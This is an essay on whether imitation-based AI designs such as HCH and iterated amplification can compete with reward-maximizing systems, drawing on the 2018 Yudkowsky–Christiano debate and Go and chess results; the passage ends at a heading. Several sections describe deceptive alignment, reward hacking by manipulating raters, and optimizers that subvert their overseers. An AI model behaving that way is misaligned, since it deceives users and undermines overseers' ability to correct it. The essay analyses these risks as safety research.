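# Can AI systems built to imitate humans compete with systems that optimize freely?

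## Imitating humans as a safety design, and the demand that it compete

Imitation learning means recording what people do in a range of situations and training an AI system to do the same. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what their designers intend, want to build very capable AI this way. They reason that an imitator, a system that only does what a person would do, ought to be about as safe as that person. Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend this idea in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. The usual alternative to an imitator is an unrestricted optimizer, a system trained or run to maximize a score by any behaviour that raises it.

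The main objection to imitators is that they will lose to unrestricted optimizers. Most developers will build an optimizer if the imitator is weaker, takes years longer to build, or costs far more. Much of the argument goes back to a 2018 exchange between the alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano about Christiano's plan for making imitators stronger than the people they copy.

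### Two training objectives

Write x for a situation, a for an action, and π(a | x) for the probability that the system gives to action a in situation x. E stands for an average over many situations. Imitation training adjusts π to

maximize E[ log π(a | x) ], where a is the action the human took.

Reinforcement learning, the standard way to train an optimizer, adjusts π to

maximize E[ R(x, a) ], where a is an action the system chose and R is a numerical reward.

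In the first case, as Cohen and Hutter describe it for neural networks, training gives the network a recorded situation and adjusts its parameters to make the recorded action more probable. In the second case, the system chooses an action itself, R scores it, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely.

The first formula reaches its maximum when π matches the human's own behaviour, and the second when π always chooses the action that scores highest on R. Suppose a person in situation x does A 70% of the time, B 30% of the time and never C, and suppose C scores highest on R. A perfect imitator does A and B as often as the person does, while a perfect optimizer always does C. C might be a brilliant solution that nobody had thought of or a trick that exploits an error in how R is computed, and the second formula doesn't distinguish between them.

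The trick is a practical worry because designers can rarely write down a reward that captures what they want. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give the example of user-reported satisfaction, which is easy to measure and usually tracks real benefit. An agent that maximizes it hard enough may keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, say that even a reward that only rarely departs from what the designers want can lead to very bad outcomes.

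Current language models combine the two objectives. Developers first train a base model only to predict text, most of it written by humans, so the base model is close to an imitator. They then apply reinforcement learning. Cohen and colleagues describe all the leading language models as reinforcement learners with a penalty for diverging too far from the base model's predictions.

### Why copying people looked safe

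The simplest version of the idea is the "copycat" in Christiano's Arbital essay *Against mimicry*. A copycat predicts what its user would do in a situation and does that. Because it is unclear what a user "would do" as a robot arm with a camera, Christiano pictures the user operating the machine by remote control, with outputs in the same format as the machine's own. The copycat "never does anything you wouldn't do," so it will not scheme to take over the world unless you would do so in its place. This argument requires no theory of the machine's inner workings. Christiano still judged the design seriously flawed, because when a machine cannot match a person exactly, the closest available copy may be a bad one. For example, a robot too slow at stacking blocks can best resemble a usually successful human by always failing. In the same period, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI),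 the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, put "robust human imitation" on its machine-learning agenda. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) asked for a measurable objective on which a system scores better the better it imitates.

Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced imitator of humans very likely won't take total control over humanity and then let everyone die. No human has ever gained such control, and very few people would accept human extinction if they had it. An imitator that did both would be a terrible copy of any human and easy to tell apart from one, and an advanced imitator will probably copy humans well.

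Most of their paper answers people who think it could happen anyway, usually because some goal-directed part inside the imitator takes over its behaviour. Yudkowsky, for instance, argues that anything able to simulate a human reasoning from ends to means must be able to reason that way itself. Cohen and Hutter accept this but deny that it makes the imitator dangerous. They argue that a routine can work out which emails a simulated person would send without sending any. They add that the planning it has to reproduce is human planning, which is decent and a bit lazy, and very different from planning that first seizes every available resource.

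Deceptive alignment is a harder case for Cohen and Hutter. In this scenario, a hidden agent inside the network imitates faithfully throughout training so that training leaves it intact, then pursues its own goals after deployment. They reply that some other part of the network must be doing the actual imitating, so the hidden agent only approves that part's output. A constant "yes" would work equally well, so training should gradually remove the agent. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive, since it depends on how the network is built.

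The first premise also has a weakness. No human has ever had the option of controlling everyone else, so history provides almost no evidence of what people would do with that power. This hardly matters for an imitator with roughly human abilities, because it is in the same position as the people it copies. The argument is weaker for an imitator with much greater abilities, because no human has been in its position. This is a problem because competing with systems that optimize freely seems to require greater abilities.

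### Getting past human level: HCH and iterated amplification

Plain imitation stops near human level because its objective has its maximum at the human's behaviour. Engineers can run the copy faster than the person or run thousands of copies at once, but each answer is still only as good as the one the person would have given. Christiano (2019) says in *Capability amplification* that powerful AI systems should improve on human abilities and judgement, and that simple imitation improves on neither. Even the robots of the time performed tasks that a person operating them by remote control would have found very hard.

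Christiano's solution is to change whom the system imitates. It can imitate a person who has AI help, and that help can itself be an imitation of a person with AI help. Repeating this without limit gives HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH" (Yudkowsky suggested the recursive name). In HCH, a human has a machine that answers any question exactly as that same human would if they had the machine too. This definition expands into a tree in which a person at the top asks copies of themselves several questions, each copy asks several more, and so on. Each person has a limited time to work, which Christiano often sets at one day.

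Nobody can run HCH. If each person asks ten questions and the tree goes six levels below the top, it already holds 1,111,111 people, or about 3,000 years of work at a day apiece, and the ideal tree has no bottom level. Iterated amplification is a procedure for approximating it with one fast model. *Amplification* makes a stronger system by letting a human use many copies of a weaker one. *Distillation* trains a single fast model to reproduce the output of that slow system. The procedure alternates them. With H for the human and M(n) for the model after n rounds, and in nearly the notation of the critique *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*,

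M(n+1) = Distill(Amplify(H, M(n))).

*Capability amplification* illustrates one round with the question of whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. The current model can't answer this directly, so the human breaks it into smaller questions for copies of the model. The human asks one copy how people quantify solubility, and learns that they measure how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed amount of water. The human then asks how much table salt will dissolve in a litre, and gets 360 grams. The same question about sugar gets 2 kilograms. The human compares the figures and, with the copies' help, can now give an answer that the model alone could not, which is that sugar is about six times more soluble.

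The process above is amplification. In distillation, the trainer pairs the original question with the final answer, leaves out the three steps in between, and trains the model to go directly from question to answer. After training on enough such pairs, covering many questions, the new model answers questions of this difficulty in one step. In the next round, the human can ask about solubility in a single subquestion while working on a larger problem, such as designing a process to separate two dissolved substances.

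Christiano and colleagues start the model off answering at random, so it is no help at first. The human can answer only the questions they could have managed alone, and the model learns to copy those simple answers. The human can then use the model's answers to work out slightly harder questions, which the model learns to answer in turn. Throughout, the human working with copies of the model stays modestly ahead of the model alone, which keeps learning to imitate the combination. The human doesn't need to see the whole problem. Given a hundred-page design document and a question about its biggest risks, they can ask copies of the model about pieces of the document and work from the answers.

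Human time is the scarce input, so Christiano and colleagues train a second model to predict which subquestions the human would ask and how the human would combine the answers, and this model generates most of the training data. They also stop using the tree of subquestions once training ends. The finished model may reach its answers in an entirely different way, including by shortcuts that treat a problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues count this as an advantage, since solving a problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient.

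Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, states exactly how this procedure relates to HCH. If the model learns perfectly from the amplified human, with unlimited data, model size and training time, the process converges to HCH. This is a fixed point: the model already answers every question as the human would with that model's help, so further rounds change nothing. Any real run stops well short of HCH, and no run goes beyond it. If no arrangement of short-lived copies of the human could do a task, more rounds of amplification will not help with it.

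### Copying the answers or seeking a high rating

Distillation can use either of the two training objectives, and the choice matters a great deal. In imitative amplification the model learns to copy the amplified human's answers. For a question q and an answer a, training will

maximize E[ log M(a | q) ], where a is the answer the amplified human gave.

In approval-based amplification the model produces its own answers, the amplified human rates them, and training pushes the ratings up:

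maximize E[ r(q, a) ], where a is the answer M gave and r is the amplified human's rating.

In the solubility example, the imitative version learns to say that sugar is about six times more soluble, with the same rounding and occasional errors as the human-plus-copies system. The approval-based version might learn to give exact figures at several temperatures because the human rates that answer higher, even though the human would never have written it. Training on approval can therefore produce answers better than the amplified human's own, but it can also produce answers that only look better, because the objective is again a score that any behaviour may raise. Unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, the judge has copies of the model to help check the work.

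The proposal has contained both versions from early on. In 2018, Christiano and colleagues used copying in experiments on toy algorithmic problems, with a hand-written program in the human's place, but they suspected that many important applications would need a learned reward instead. When Christiano, who invented the scheme, named HCH in January 2016, he said he did not know whether either version would be as capable as the learning algorithm underneath it. His intuition was that the version trained on human evaluations probably could be, but that the version that imitates humans by predicting them probably could not.

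### Two kinds of competitiveness

How much loss is tolerable depends on what other developers can build. Hubinger distinguishes two kinds of competitiveness. *Training competitiveness* is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training method without losing that lead, that is, whether the method can produce its system about as soon and as cheaply as the alternatives. *Performance competitiveness* is whether the finished system is about as capable as the alternatives, so that it can do the work people want from advanced AI.

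A method can pass one test and fail the other. Imitative amplification might produce an excellent system too late, for example if developers insist on inspecting each model for dangerous behaviour and the models are too opaque ever to pass. Or it might produce a system on time that can't do the hardest work, if that work needs flashes of insight that no tree of people can reproduce. In 2020, Hubinger guessed that imitating human language would be competitive for highly cognitive tasks, such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control.

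Hubinger's "do nothing" proposal shows why either kind matters. A lab that builds nothing cannot cause a catastrophe with its AI, but the world remains as dangerous as before because everyone else carries on. A safe method that nobody uses doesn't reduce the danger either. To do that, a safe system has to replace a dangerous one or be useful in some other way. The ways Hubinger lists are showing others how to build advanced AI safely, helping with further alignment research, and giving its owners a decisive advantage that they can use to lower the risk. The last two plainly need a capable system. In practice the first does too, because a demonstration that safe AI is possible but much worse would not persuade many competitors to switch.

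Cohen and Hutter want governments to restrict AI systems that plan over the long term to maximize reward, while treating imitators more leniently. If such a restriction were effective, an imitator would only have to compete with the systems the law still allowed. Christiano's plan has no such protection. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* records that he cares more than MIRI does about making aligned AI competitive with unaligned AI.

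### The 2018 exchange

Yudkowsky wrote his objections to Christiano's approach on 16 March 2018. Christiano added replies between the paragraphs, and MIRI (2018) published the result on its blog on 19 May, basically unedited. Yudkowsky was working from earlier essays and conversation, because Christiano's paper with Shlegeris and Amodei did not appear until October. He warned readers that he might be criticizing a straw version of Christiano's views, and some of Christiano's replies confirm that he was.

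Yudkowsky very much liked that an exact imitation of a human would have exactly that human's alignment, good or bad, unlike a reinforcement learner trained to maximize the same human's approval. Exact imitation would also avoid what he called the X-and-only-X problem, the gap between checking that an output does X and checking that it was optimized for nothing besides X. Christiano agreed, but wrote that perfect imitation was not plausible and that his plan did not rely on it. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimization internally, combine them in a way that adds capability without adding harmful optimization, and repeat. Imperfect copies would "mess up all over the place", which would make the system less competent, but he aimed to keep those mistakes from making it less aligned.

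Yudkowsky was most bothered by how his objections combined. He could see answers to them individually, but each answer seemed to make another problem worse, and he knew of no single setting of all the variables at which the scheme worked. For example, learning a closer copy of a person takes a more powerful AI, but a looser copy may not keep the person's good character. Letting each simulated person think for a month instead of a day makes every training example far harder to produce.

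He therefore ended with a list of what he would have to believe, all at once, before he took a practical interest. He called the permitted degree of imperfection D. A D-imitation is a copy of a person with that much error, and a DD-imitation is a similarly imperfect copy of a whole system assembled from D-imitations. The conditions, lightly condensed, are these:

1. AI powerful enough to learn both kinds of imitation arrives before other, unaligned AI has ended the world.
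2. Both kinds robustly preserve the goodness of the people they copy, despite the errors.
3. The copies combine into enough cognitive power for a "pivotal act", Yudkowsky's term for a step large enough to head off catastrophe from anyone else's AI. They combine in such a way that the alignment of the parts carries over to the whole, and imperfect copying of the whole preserves this.
4. Developers can trust the learner. Either they can trust a single AI of that power to do the copying faithfully (in which case, Yudkowsky asked, why not use the same method to align a powerful AI directly?), or they have a scheme for extracting faithful copies from many powerful AIs that they mostly do not trust.
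5. If they take the second route, samples and computation stay affordable. Yudkowsky suggested a pool of about 100 vetted people. He would also consider millions of samples, though not billions, from anyone who could show how to organize millions of mostly unvetted people and how to make the politics work. On computation he wanted a slowdown more like 20 to 1 than 1,000,000 to 1.

Christiano accepted that these were all legitimate difficulties for his proposal. He largely agreed with Yudkowsky's description of them, though not with his account of what Christiano believed at the time. He mainly disagreed about the alternatives, which he thought faced many of the same problems.

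## Is copying a human harder than outperforming one?

In 2018, Yudkowsky wrote that "exact imitation is a bigger ask than superior capability," an objection that applies before any amplification begins. If he is right, then by the time a lab can build a faithful copy of a person, it and its rivals can already build something more capable than a person.

Yudkowsky's first example was Honinbo Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Japanese Go master. A program only has to play better Go than Shusaku to beat him, but for a scholar to be unable to tell them apart, it has to play as well as he did and also share his tastes, habits and mistakes. Yudkowsky's second example was a pocket calculator. A human is much smarter than a calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper, because imitating it requires all of the calculator's abilities on top of the human's own. He applied the same reasoning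 to an AI that passes a strong Turing test, in which judges question it and try to tell it apart from a human. That AI would need every human ability that could show up during the test as well as its own, so it would probably be smarter than any human on Earth.

Yudkowsky concluded that a learner able to copy humans exactly would already be a superintelligence, because it would have to be able to learn systems equivalent to whole human brains. A scheme that starts from exact copies would therefore first need a superintelligence, which nobody would have aligned yet. He thought it would take a very powerful AI even to copy people with an IQ of 90 for one day, closely enough that the copies stay intelligent and decent inside a strange bureaucracy.

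Christiano agreed completely and said this was why he did not rely on perfect imitation. He relied instead on oversight by a smarter AI with insight into the weaker one's reasoning, and on techniques for finding situations in which a system is likely to behave badly. He wrote that if Yudkowsky could convince him that either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed.

The examples prove less than they seem to, because a perfect imitator needs every ability of its target but doesn't have to be better than its target at anything. A person with pencil and paper can reproduce a calculator's answers without being better at arithmetic than the calculator. The AI in the Turing test example is smarter than every human only because Yudkowsky assumes it also has abilities humans lack.

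Copying also gets much easier when a rough copy is enough. Someone who estimates 48 × 52 as "about 2,500" imitates a calculator poorly, since the exact answer is 2,496, but the estimate is good enough for most shopping. No test can distinguish an exact imitation from the original, while a useful imitation does the same work about as well, though an expert could spot differences. Amplification can gain capability from useful copies, but the argument for its safety weakens as the copies become less exact.

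### When the closest copy always fails

Settling for an inexact copy means deciding which one to prefer. Christiano's Arbital essay against mimicry uses a block-stacking robot to show how badly this choice can go. The human it copies stacks the blocks in about 3 seconds in 95% of trials and knocks the pile over in the other 5%. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock the pile over just as the human does.

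The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For the robot's behaviour measured against the human's, it is

KL(robot || human) = Σ robot(b) · ln( robot(b) / human(b) ),

where the sum runs over the possible behaviours b. An exact copy has a divergence of zero.

| | Human | Robot that always fails | Robot that always succeeds slowly |
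|---|---|---|---|
| Stacks in 3 seconds | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Stacks in 10 seconds | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pile collapses | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| KL(robot \|\| human) | | ln 20 ≈ 3.0 | infinite |
| KL(human \|\| robot) | | infinite | infinite |

Measured by divergence, a robot that always fails is a closer copy of the human than any robot that sometimes stacks the blocks slowly. The human fails one time in twenty, so the divergence of the robot that always fails is ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The human never stacks the blocks slowly, so for a robot that does, the formula divides by zero and the divergence is infinite, even if the robot succeeds in only one trial out of a thousand.

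The result holds even if the human occasionally takes 10 seconds. Suppose the human succeeds in 3 seconds in 94.9% of trials, succeeds in 10 seconds in 0.1%, and fails in the other 5%. The closest robot then has the same 1-to-50 ratio of slow successes to failures as the human, so it still fails 98% of the time.

Swapping the two distributions and minimizing KL(human || robot), which is equivalent to ordinary imitation training, doesn't help either. The human usually stacks the blocks in 3 seconds and the robot never can, so this divergence is infinite whatever the robot does, and minimizing it doesn't favor the useful robot over the useless one.

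Christiano mentions two other measures, and the failing robot scores better than the slow one on both. The failing robot does the same thing as the human 5% of the time, while the slow robot never does. The failing robot is also slightly harder to detect. If a trial is equally likely to come from the human or the robot, the best possible judge who watches it will correctly identify which one it was 97.5% of the time with the failing robot and every time with the slow one.

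The user wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly, which the human it imitates never does. Christiano thought the sensible response was to fall back on maximizing either the outcome or a rater's score for how well the robot's actions reproduce the intended behaviour. Both options give the robot a score to pursue, and imitation was originally appealing because it didn't need one.

Language models avoid part of this problem because they give every word some probability, so KL(human || model) stays finite and training can keep reducing it. The problem returns in longer pieces of work, where a model that can't follow the mathematics in a proof can still copy the style of one. Pure imitation also gives the model no reason to take a slower route that it could manage but that no human wrote down.

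### Go and chess

Games allow a direct test of Yudkowsky's claim, because researchers can measure both how well a program copies people and how well it plays.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games, starting from random moves and playing against itself. Before each move, its search ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. Training adjusted its neural network to predict the moves the search favored, and the improved network made the next round of search stronger. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a second network for comparison, with the same architecture, to predict the moves in amateur human games.

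The human-trained network was better at matching human moves. Its first choice matched the human's move in 54.3% of positions from professional games, against 49.0% for the self-taught network after three days of training. But the self-taught player was much stronger, and beat the human-trained player within its first 24 hours of training. A larger self-taught network still matched only 51.3% of professional moves after 40 days. By then AlphaGo Zero, the self-taught program, had an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version of AlphaGo that defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. On that scale, a player 200 points ahead wins about three games in four.

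A program can therefore become far stronger than any human while remaining a mediocre copy of one, as the Shusaku example suggests. This doesn't make copying the harder task, because the human-trained network also took only three days to train. A decent copy of human play even came before the first superhuman program. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) trained a network on professional games that predicted the expert's move in 55% of positions, matching the accuracy of a strong (6 dan) human player. Without any search, it also beat the traditional program GnuGo in 97% of games. AlphaGo, the first program to reach superhuman strength, beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015.

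People don't always play the same move in the same position, so a score of 55% may be closer to exact than it sounds. If a player chooses their favourite move 70% of the time, even a perfect imitator's first choice will match only 70% of the player's moves. These scores can rank imitators, but they don't measure how close the best one is to an exact copy.

In chess, computers outperformed humans before they could imitate them well. They were clearly superhuman by 2005, but *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) found that existing engines were still poor at predicting human moves. Limiting the search depth of the engine Stockfish did not make it play like weaker humans. Of the 15 depth-limited versions tested, the strongest was the best predictor for players at almost every level, including players it would have easily beaten. Leela, an open-source program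 built on AlphaGo Zero's methods, matched 46% of human moves at best. The paper's own network, Maia, which was trained on human games and run without any search, matched over 52%.

Superhuman chess programs did not imitate humans well, even when handicapped. But the fifteen-year gap is weak evidence about which task is harder, because programmers had spent decades on winning and few had tried to build a good imitator.

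Imitation has improved since. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compared Maia's successors on 884,049 positions from fast online games. The comparison included Allie, a network that treats a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model treats text (*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, 2024).

| System | Human moves matched | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Maia (version nearest the player's rating) | 51.6% | 92 million |
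| Maia-2 | 52.0% | 23 million |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% | 175 billion |
| Allie | 55.7% | 355 million |
| Allie with search | 55.9% | 355 million |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% | 79 million |

Maia-3 uses a new architecture that Monroe and colleagues also built into the chess engine Leela. Leela's network learned from games the engine played against itself, and the new architecture added more than 100 Elo points. Versions of Leela with this architecture later beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments. The same architecture can therefore produce the best known predictor of human chess moves or one of the strongest players in the world, depending on which games it learns from.

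All the systems in the table copy a typical player with a given rating, which is easier than copying one person. *Matilda* (2026), a paper that builds on Maia-3, reviews attempts to copy individuals. Retraining Maia on one player's games raised its accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points, but only for players with at least 5,000 recorded games. With about 1,000 games, the ordinary Maia often did better. A newer method needs only about 20 games, because it starts from similar players. Other programs can identify a player from their games with high accuracy, and such a program might be better at detecting a fake Shusaku than any scholar. The closest Go system to Yudkowsky's example is a network in the program KataGo that predicts human moves for a chosen strength and era. It is useful for studying how people played, but predicting such moves is a much lower standard than passing for one master.

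An optimizer can also ignore anything about people that doesn't affect its score. Stockfish can play well without modeling how amateurs misplay endgames, but Maia needs such a model to predict their moves accurately. This advantage should shrink in work such as negotiation, where an optimizer has to predict people too.

### Predicting what people write

Yudkowsky extended his argument to language models in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He argued that predicting what someone will write can take more intelligence than writing it, so a GPT's base model could need more than human intelligence to predict text that humans wrote.

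Predicting what a person writes can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The writer picks 101 and 103, multiplies them, and writes "10,403, 101, 103". A reader who has seen only 10,403 has to factor it to predict what comes next. With large enough primes, multiplying is still easy but factoring is impossible in practice. Similarly, a scientist writes down the result of an experiment after running it, but a model has to predict the result. An author may also spend days on a passage that the model must predict with a fixed amount of computation per word.

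To imitate a person's mistakes, a system has to predict which ones they will make, even though the person makes them without trying. Yudkowsky compared such a system to an actress who knows someone well enough to play them, errors included, without being equally prone to error herself.

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) found something like this in Maia-2, which predicts the moves of players at a given rating. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when it imitates a low-rated player and finds the best move when it imitates a high-rated one. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to detect 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces. The probes averaged about 96% accuracy, which hardly varied with the rating Maia-2 imitated. Even when it played like a novice, the network still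 represented threats that it failed to respond to.

Jiao and colleagues next retrained only the last layer of the network, which turns its internal state into a move. In the lowest rating band, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8% on positions not used in the retraining. This is good evidence that an imitator can have much more skill than the person it is imitating. But Jiao and colleagues chose positions that Maia-2 already solved when it imitated its strongest players, so the result isn't evidence that an imitator can have more skill than everyone it learned from.

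In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky made the stronger claim that a GPT's training task is "harder than being an actual human", and called this a mathematical truth. Some commenters objected that he was comparing a task with a level of performance. They argued that humans also face tasks that nobody does perfectly, and that predicting text well enough to function as a typical human is clearly easier than predicting it almost perfectly. Others defended him, saying he meant only that training keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level. Another commenter distinguished the training task from the finished model. Training rewards prediction, but the finished model can produce new text by repeatedly sampling from its own predictions, so this commenter preferred to call it a "simulator".

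The defenders' version is correct, but it helps an imitator compete less than it might seem to. A better predictor usually has a better idea of what a person would write, but it still writes what that person would have written. Lists of prime factors are an exception, because the correct continuation contains an answer that the writer got by an easier route. In most other cases, something besides imitation has to draw out the extra ability, as the retraining did with Maia-2.

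The hardest predictions also matter very little to how useful a copy is. If one word in a million is a prime factor that the model cannot guess, and each miss adds 10 nats of loss, then missing all of them raises the average loss by only 0.00001 nats per word. A model can fail at every prediction that would take superhuman intelligence and still be good at nearly everything else in the text.

Language models became useful well before they became exact imitators. The essay *GPT-4 prediction* notes that GPT-3 learned to translate with great skill at a smaller scale than it needed to learn fairly simple arithmetic. Neither GPT-3 nor the first ChatGPT could understand Morse code. GPT-3.5 matched more human chess moves than Maia-2 did, although GPT-3.5 wasn't designed to play chess. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* cautions that a fair comparison is hard because GPT-3.5 is far larger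 and may have seen much more chess data. Yudkowsky himself wrote in his 2023 post that GPT-4 was still not as smart as a human in many ways.

His 2018 claim may well hold for exact copies, and these examples don't refute it. But developers built useful imitators of human writing before any generally superhuman system existed, so they didn't need a superintelligence to start. The imitators were not slightly worse than people at every task, but uneven in ability. GPT-3, for example, translated well but had trouble with sums. This unevenness matters for Christiano's tree, where one wrong sum can spoil every result that depends on it.

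## Can many short human thoughts add up to expert research?

A tree of copied people can fail because the copies are bad or, even with perfect copies, because the work doesn't divide into pieces that one person can finish in a day. Yudkowsky suspected that much expert work can't be divided this way, and in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, his side of the 2018 exchange, he named a task to test this.

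### The Hessian-free challenge

In Yudkowsky's test, smart people who know only concrete arithmetic must together invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks. The system can use any number of people, but each works for only one day, by the end of which they can understand algebra, and can't return. Ordinary training changes a network's parameters in the direction that reduces its error fastest, while Hessian-free optimization also uses curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the error changes. It computes the curvature along one direction at a time, so it never has to write down the Hessian, the full table of second derivatives, which would have a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters.

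Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimization because it has no everyday metaphor, though he admitted that nobody used it any more. A teacher can explain a second derivative as acceleration, but no similar comparison would let someone without calculus use Hessian-free optimization in an engineering design. Even if one existed, people who didn't know calculus would be very unlikely to come up with it.

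Yudkowsky saw two ways the system could succeed, and neither supports Christiano's argument. In the first, someone in the system comes to understand the method, but the rules give nobody enough time to do that. In the second, nobody understands it, and the people carry out a program whose purpose they can't see. Each person might get a card that says "if the last symbol was 1, write 0 and pass this to the left." Enough people following enough cards can run any computer program, including an AI that understands calculus. A commenter on the exchange called people in this position "human transistors", and Yudkowsky compared them to an immortal dog trained to operate a computer.

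The second possibility undermines the safety argument, which relied on the good intentions of the people being imitated. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from the philosopher John Searle, in which a man who speaks only English sits in a room and follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. The room as a whole can hold a conversation in Chinese, but the man can't use it to order the food he likes. In the same way, kind people who operate a program they don't understand have no influence over what it does. Yudkowsky added that letting them break the rules when they see fit wouldn't help, since they can't tell whether the system is using Hessian-free optimization for good or evil.

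Christiano had already posed almost the same problem. In an appendix to *Capability amplification*, first posted in October 2016, he asks how people who live for one day and have never encountered calculus could write a very good textbook on general relativity. The natural approaches all need at least one person who understands the theory, and it may be impossible to teach it to anyone in a day. In that case, the understanding would have to be spread over many people, who would still have to write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly. He wrote that this "sounds like a hard problem."

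One commenter, Eli, thought that companies show how a hierarchy can be more capable than its members while someone at the top still knows roughly what it is doing. A large company does things that none of its employees could do alone, its executives understand the overall plan without knowing every detail, and it usually doesn't go wildly off course. This is a fair answer to the claim that a group must be either limited to what one member understands or out of everyone's control. It is a weaker answer to the Hessian-free challenge, because a company that needs calculus can hire people who spent years learning it, and Yudkowsky's system can't.

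### A Go player with no scoreboard

Christiano offered AlphaGo, whose network learns from its own search, as a model of amplification. Yudkowsky thought this way of learning worked because the rules of Go determine who won. The result of the game corrects the network's play, however strange it becomes.

He asked Christiano to imagine a different Go player, a recurrent neural network (RNN), which takes its own previous internal state as input. Its moves get somewhat better the longer it runs. An engineer trains a second network to produce, in one go, the state that the first reaches after 100 steps, runs the first network for another 200 steps from there, trains on the result, and repeats. This only gets the RNN to its eventual state faster, though it looks like amplification and distillation. If the RNN stops improving after a while, so does the scheme, because it gets no outside information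 about which moves win.

Many short steps can lead smoothly to a wrong answer, as a calculation of the square root of 2 shows. You can find it by starting with 1 and repeatedly averaging the current guess with 2 divided by that guess. This gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142, which is correct to four decimal places. Someone who misremembers the 2 in the rule as 2.1 gets 1.55, 1.4524 and 1.4491, which converge just as smoothly on the wrong number. Finding the mistake takes an outside check, such as squaring the answer.

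Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting the human think for arbitrarily long. He didn't think this was a strong objection, because he expected even people who each had only a short time to converge eventually on good enough answers. Yudkowsky was willing to grant this for a civilization of long-lived Paul Christianos, which he believed "could do nice things." But Christiano's scheme couldn't use long-lived people, because every training example would then take a month of someone's time. The realistic version would also start with agents less capable than Christiano, possibly less capable than an average person. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who live for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel.

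One person thinking for a thousand years could probably work out Hessian-free optimization, since people invented it in much less time. A chain of 365,000 people who each think for one day has the same total time, but each person first has to find out what the people before them did. Christiano's reply applies to the chain only if people can pass on what they learn.

### Dividing up what an expert knows

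Christiano was optimistic mainly because he thought formal knowledge is easy to divide. Yudkowsky had used calculus as an example of knowledge that can't be distributed, and Christiano answered that anything people can formalize can be distributed. An expert uses intuition to reach a conclusion quickly, and a large group can reach it slowly by following the formal rules. No single person has to hold the whole theory in mind. If a theory says that reality is the only thing that satisfies conditions A and B, one person can be responsible for A and another for B.

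Suppose someone wants the derivative of x² · sin x. One person looks up the product rule, which requires the derivative of each factor. A second person looks up x² and returns 2x, while a third looks up sin x and returns cos x. The first person combines these into 2x · sin x + x² · cos x, which is correct, although none of the three needs to know what a derivative is.

The example supports Christiano on capability, but the three people are close to being human transistors. They also started with a rule book and a well-defined question. To invent Hessian-free optimization, people would have to decide that curvature is worth using and notice that the full table is unnecessary, and they couldn't get either step from a rule book. They could try huge numbers of candidate ideas instead of having the insight, but that would be a powerful search, which has its own dangers.

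Christiano recognized that if people only check by mechanical calculation that a theory predicts well, the theory itself might be a goal-directed program that behaves well until it has a chance to do harm. He thought a second group could inspect the theory for this. A harmful program has to compute how to subvert the system, and people can notice this as long as they can break that computation into pieces they understand. Safety therefore depends on the same assumption as capability, that people who each work only briefly can divide up the work of understanding something none of them understands alone.

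Christiano's safety argument depended on avoiding harmful optimization. He accepted that having well-meaning people in the system was not enough, because they could still run a harmful optimizer, in which case "we're back to square one." Yudkowsky had described one such case, in which the people collectively run a search for whatever they will approve of. He expected a process much smarter than the people to find ways to manipulate them. Christiano concluded that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far cognitive work can be broken into smaller pieces, and he hoped experiments could settle the question.

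Some abilities may be impossible to split into short tasks. *Capability amplification* gives an artificial example. Suppose a person's brain contains a random rule that assigns 0 or 1 to every string of bits, and the only way to learn a string's value is to read the string to that person at one bit per second. The person can hear 86,400 bits in a day. No number of copies of the person who each work for one day can find the value of a string of 86,401 bits, because hearing part of a string tells them nothing about the value of the whole.

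Whether this matters depends on what the rule contains. If its values are random, nobody needs them. Christiano's worst case was a rule that encodes how to make accurate predictions, because a system without it might lose out to a system that has it. A scientist's trained judgement could be like this if it works only when the scientist has the whole problem in mind. Christiano replied that the group doesn't need to extract this judgement from the scientist's brain if it can relearn the skill from scratch, using new data from the world where necessary. He thought the open question was whether people who had never trained for a task could still collectively learn to do it, which is also the question in the Hessian-free challenge.

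Christiano also pointed out that the group doesn't have to be efficient. In *Capability amplification*, the human and their helpers may take a whole day, or 86,400 times as long, to improve on a model that answers in one second. The trained model stands in for nearly the whole tree, so only a few of the people ever work. Dividing problems inefficiently mainly adds rounds of training, and he expected the pace to depend mostly on how fast the model can learn. This is a good answer to the objection that a million people would be slower than one expert, but it doesn't help with a task that the million people can't do at any speed.

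### How short is too short?

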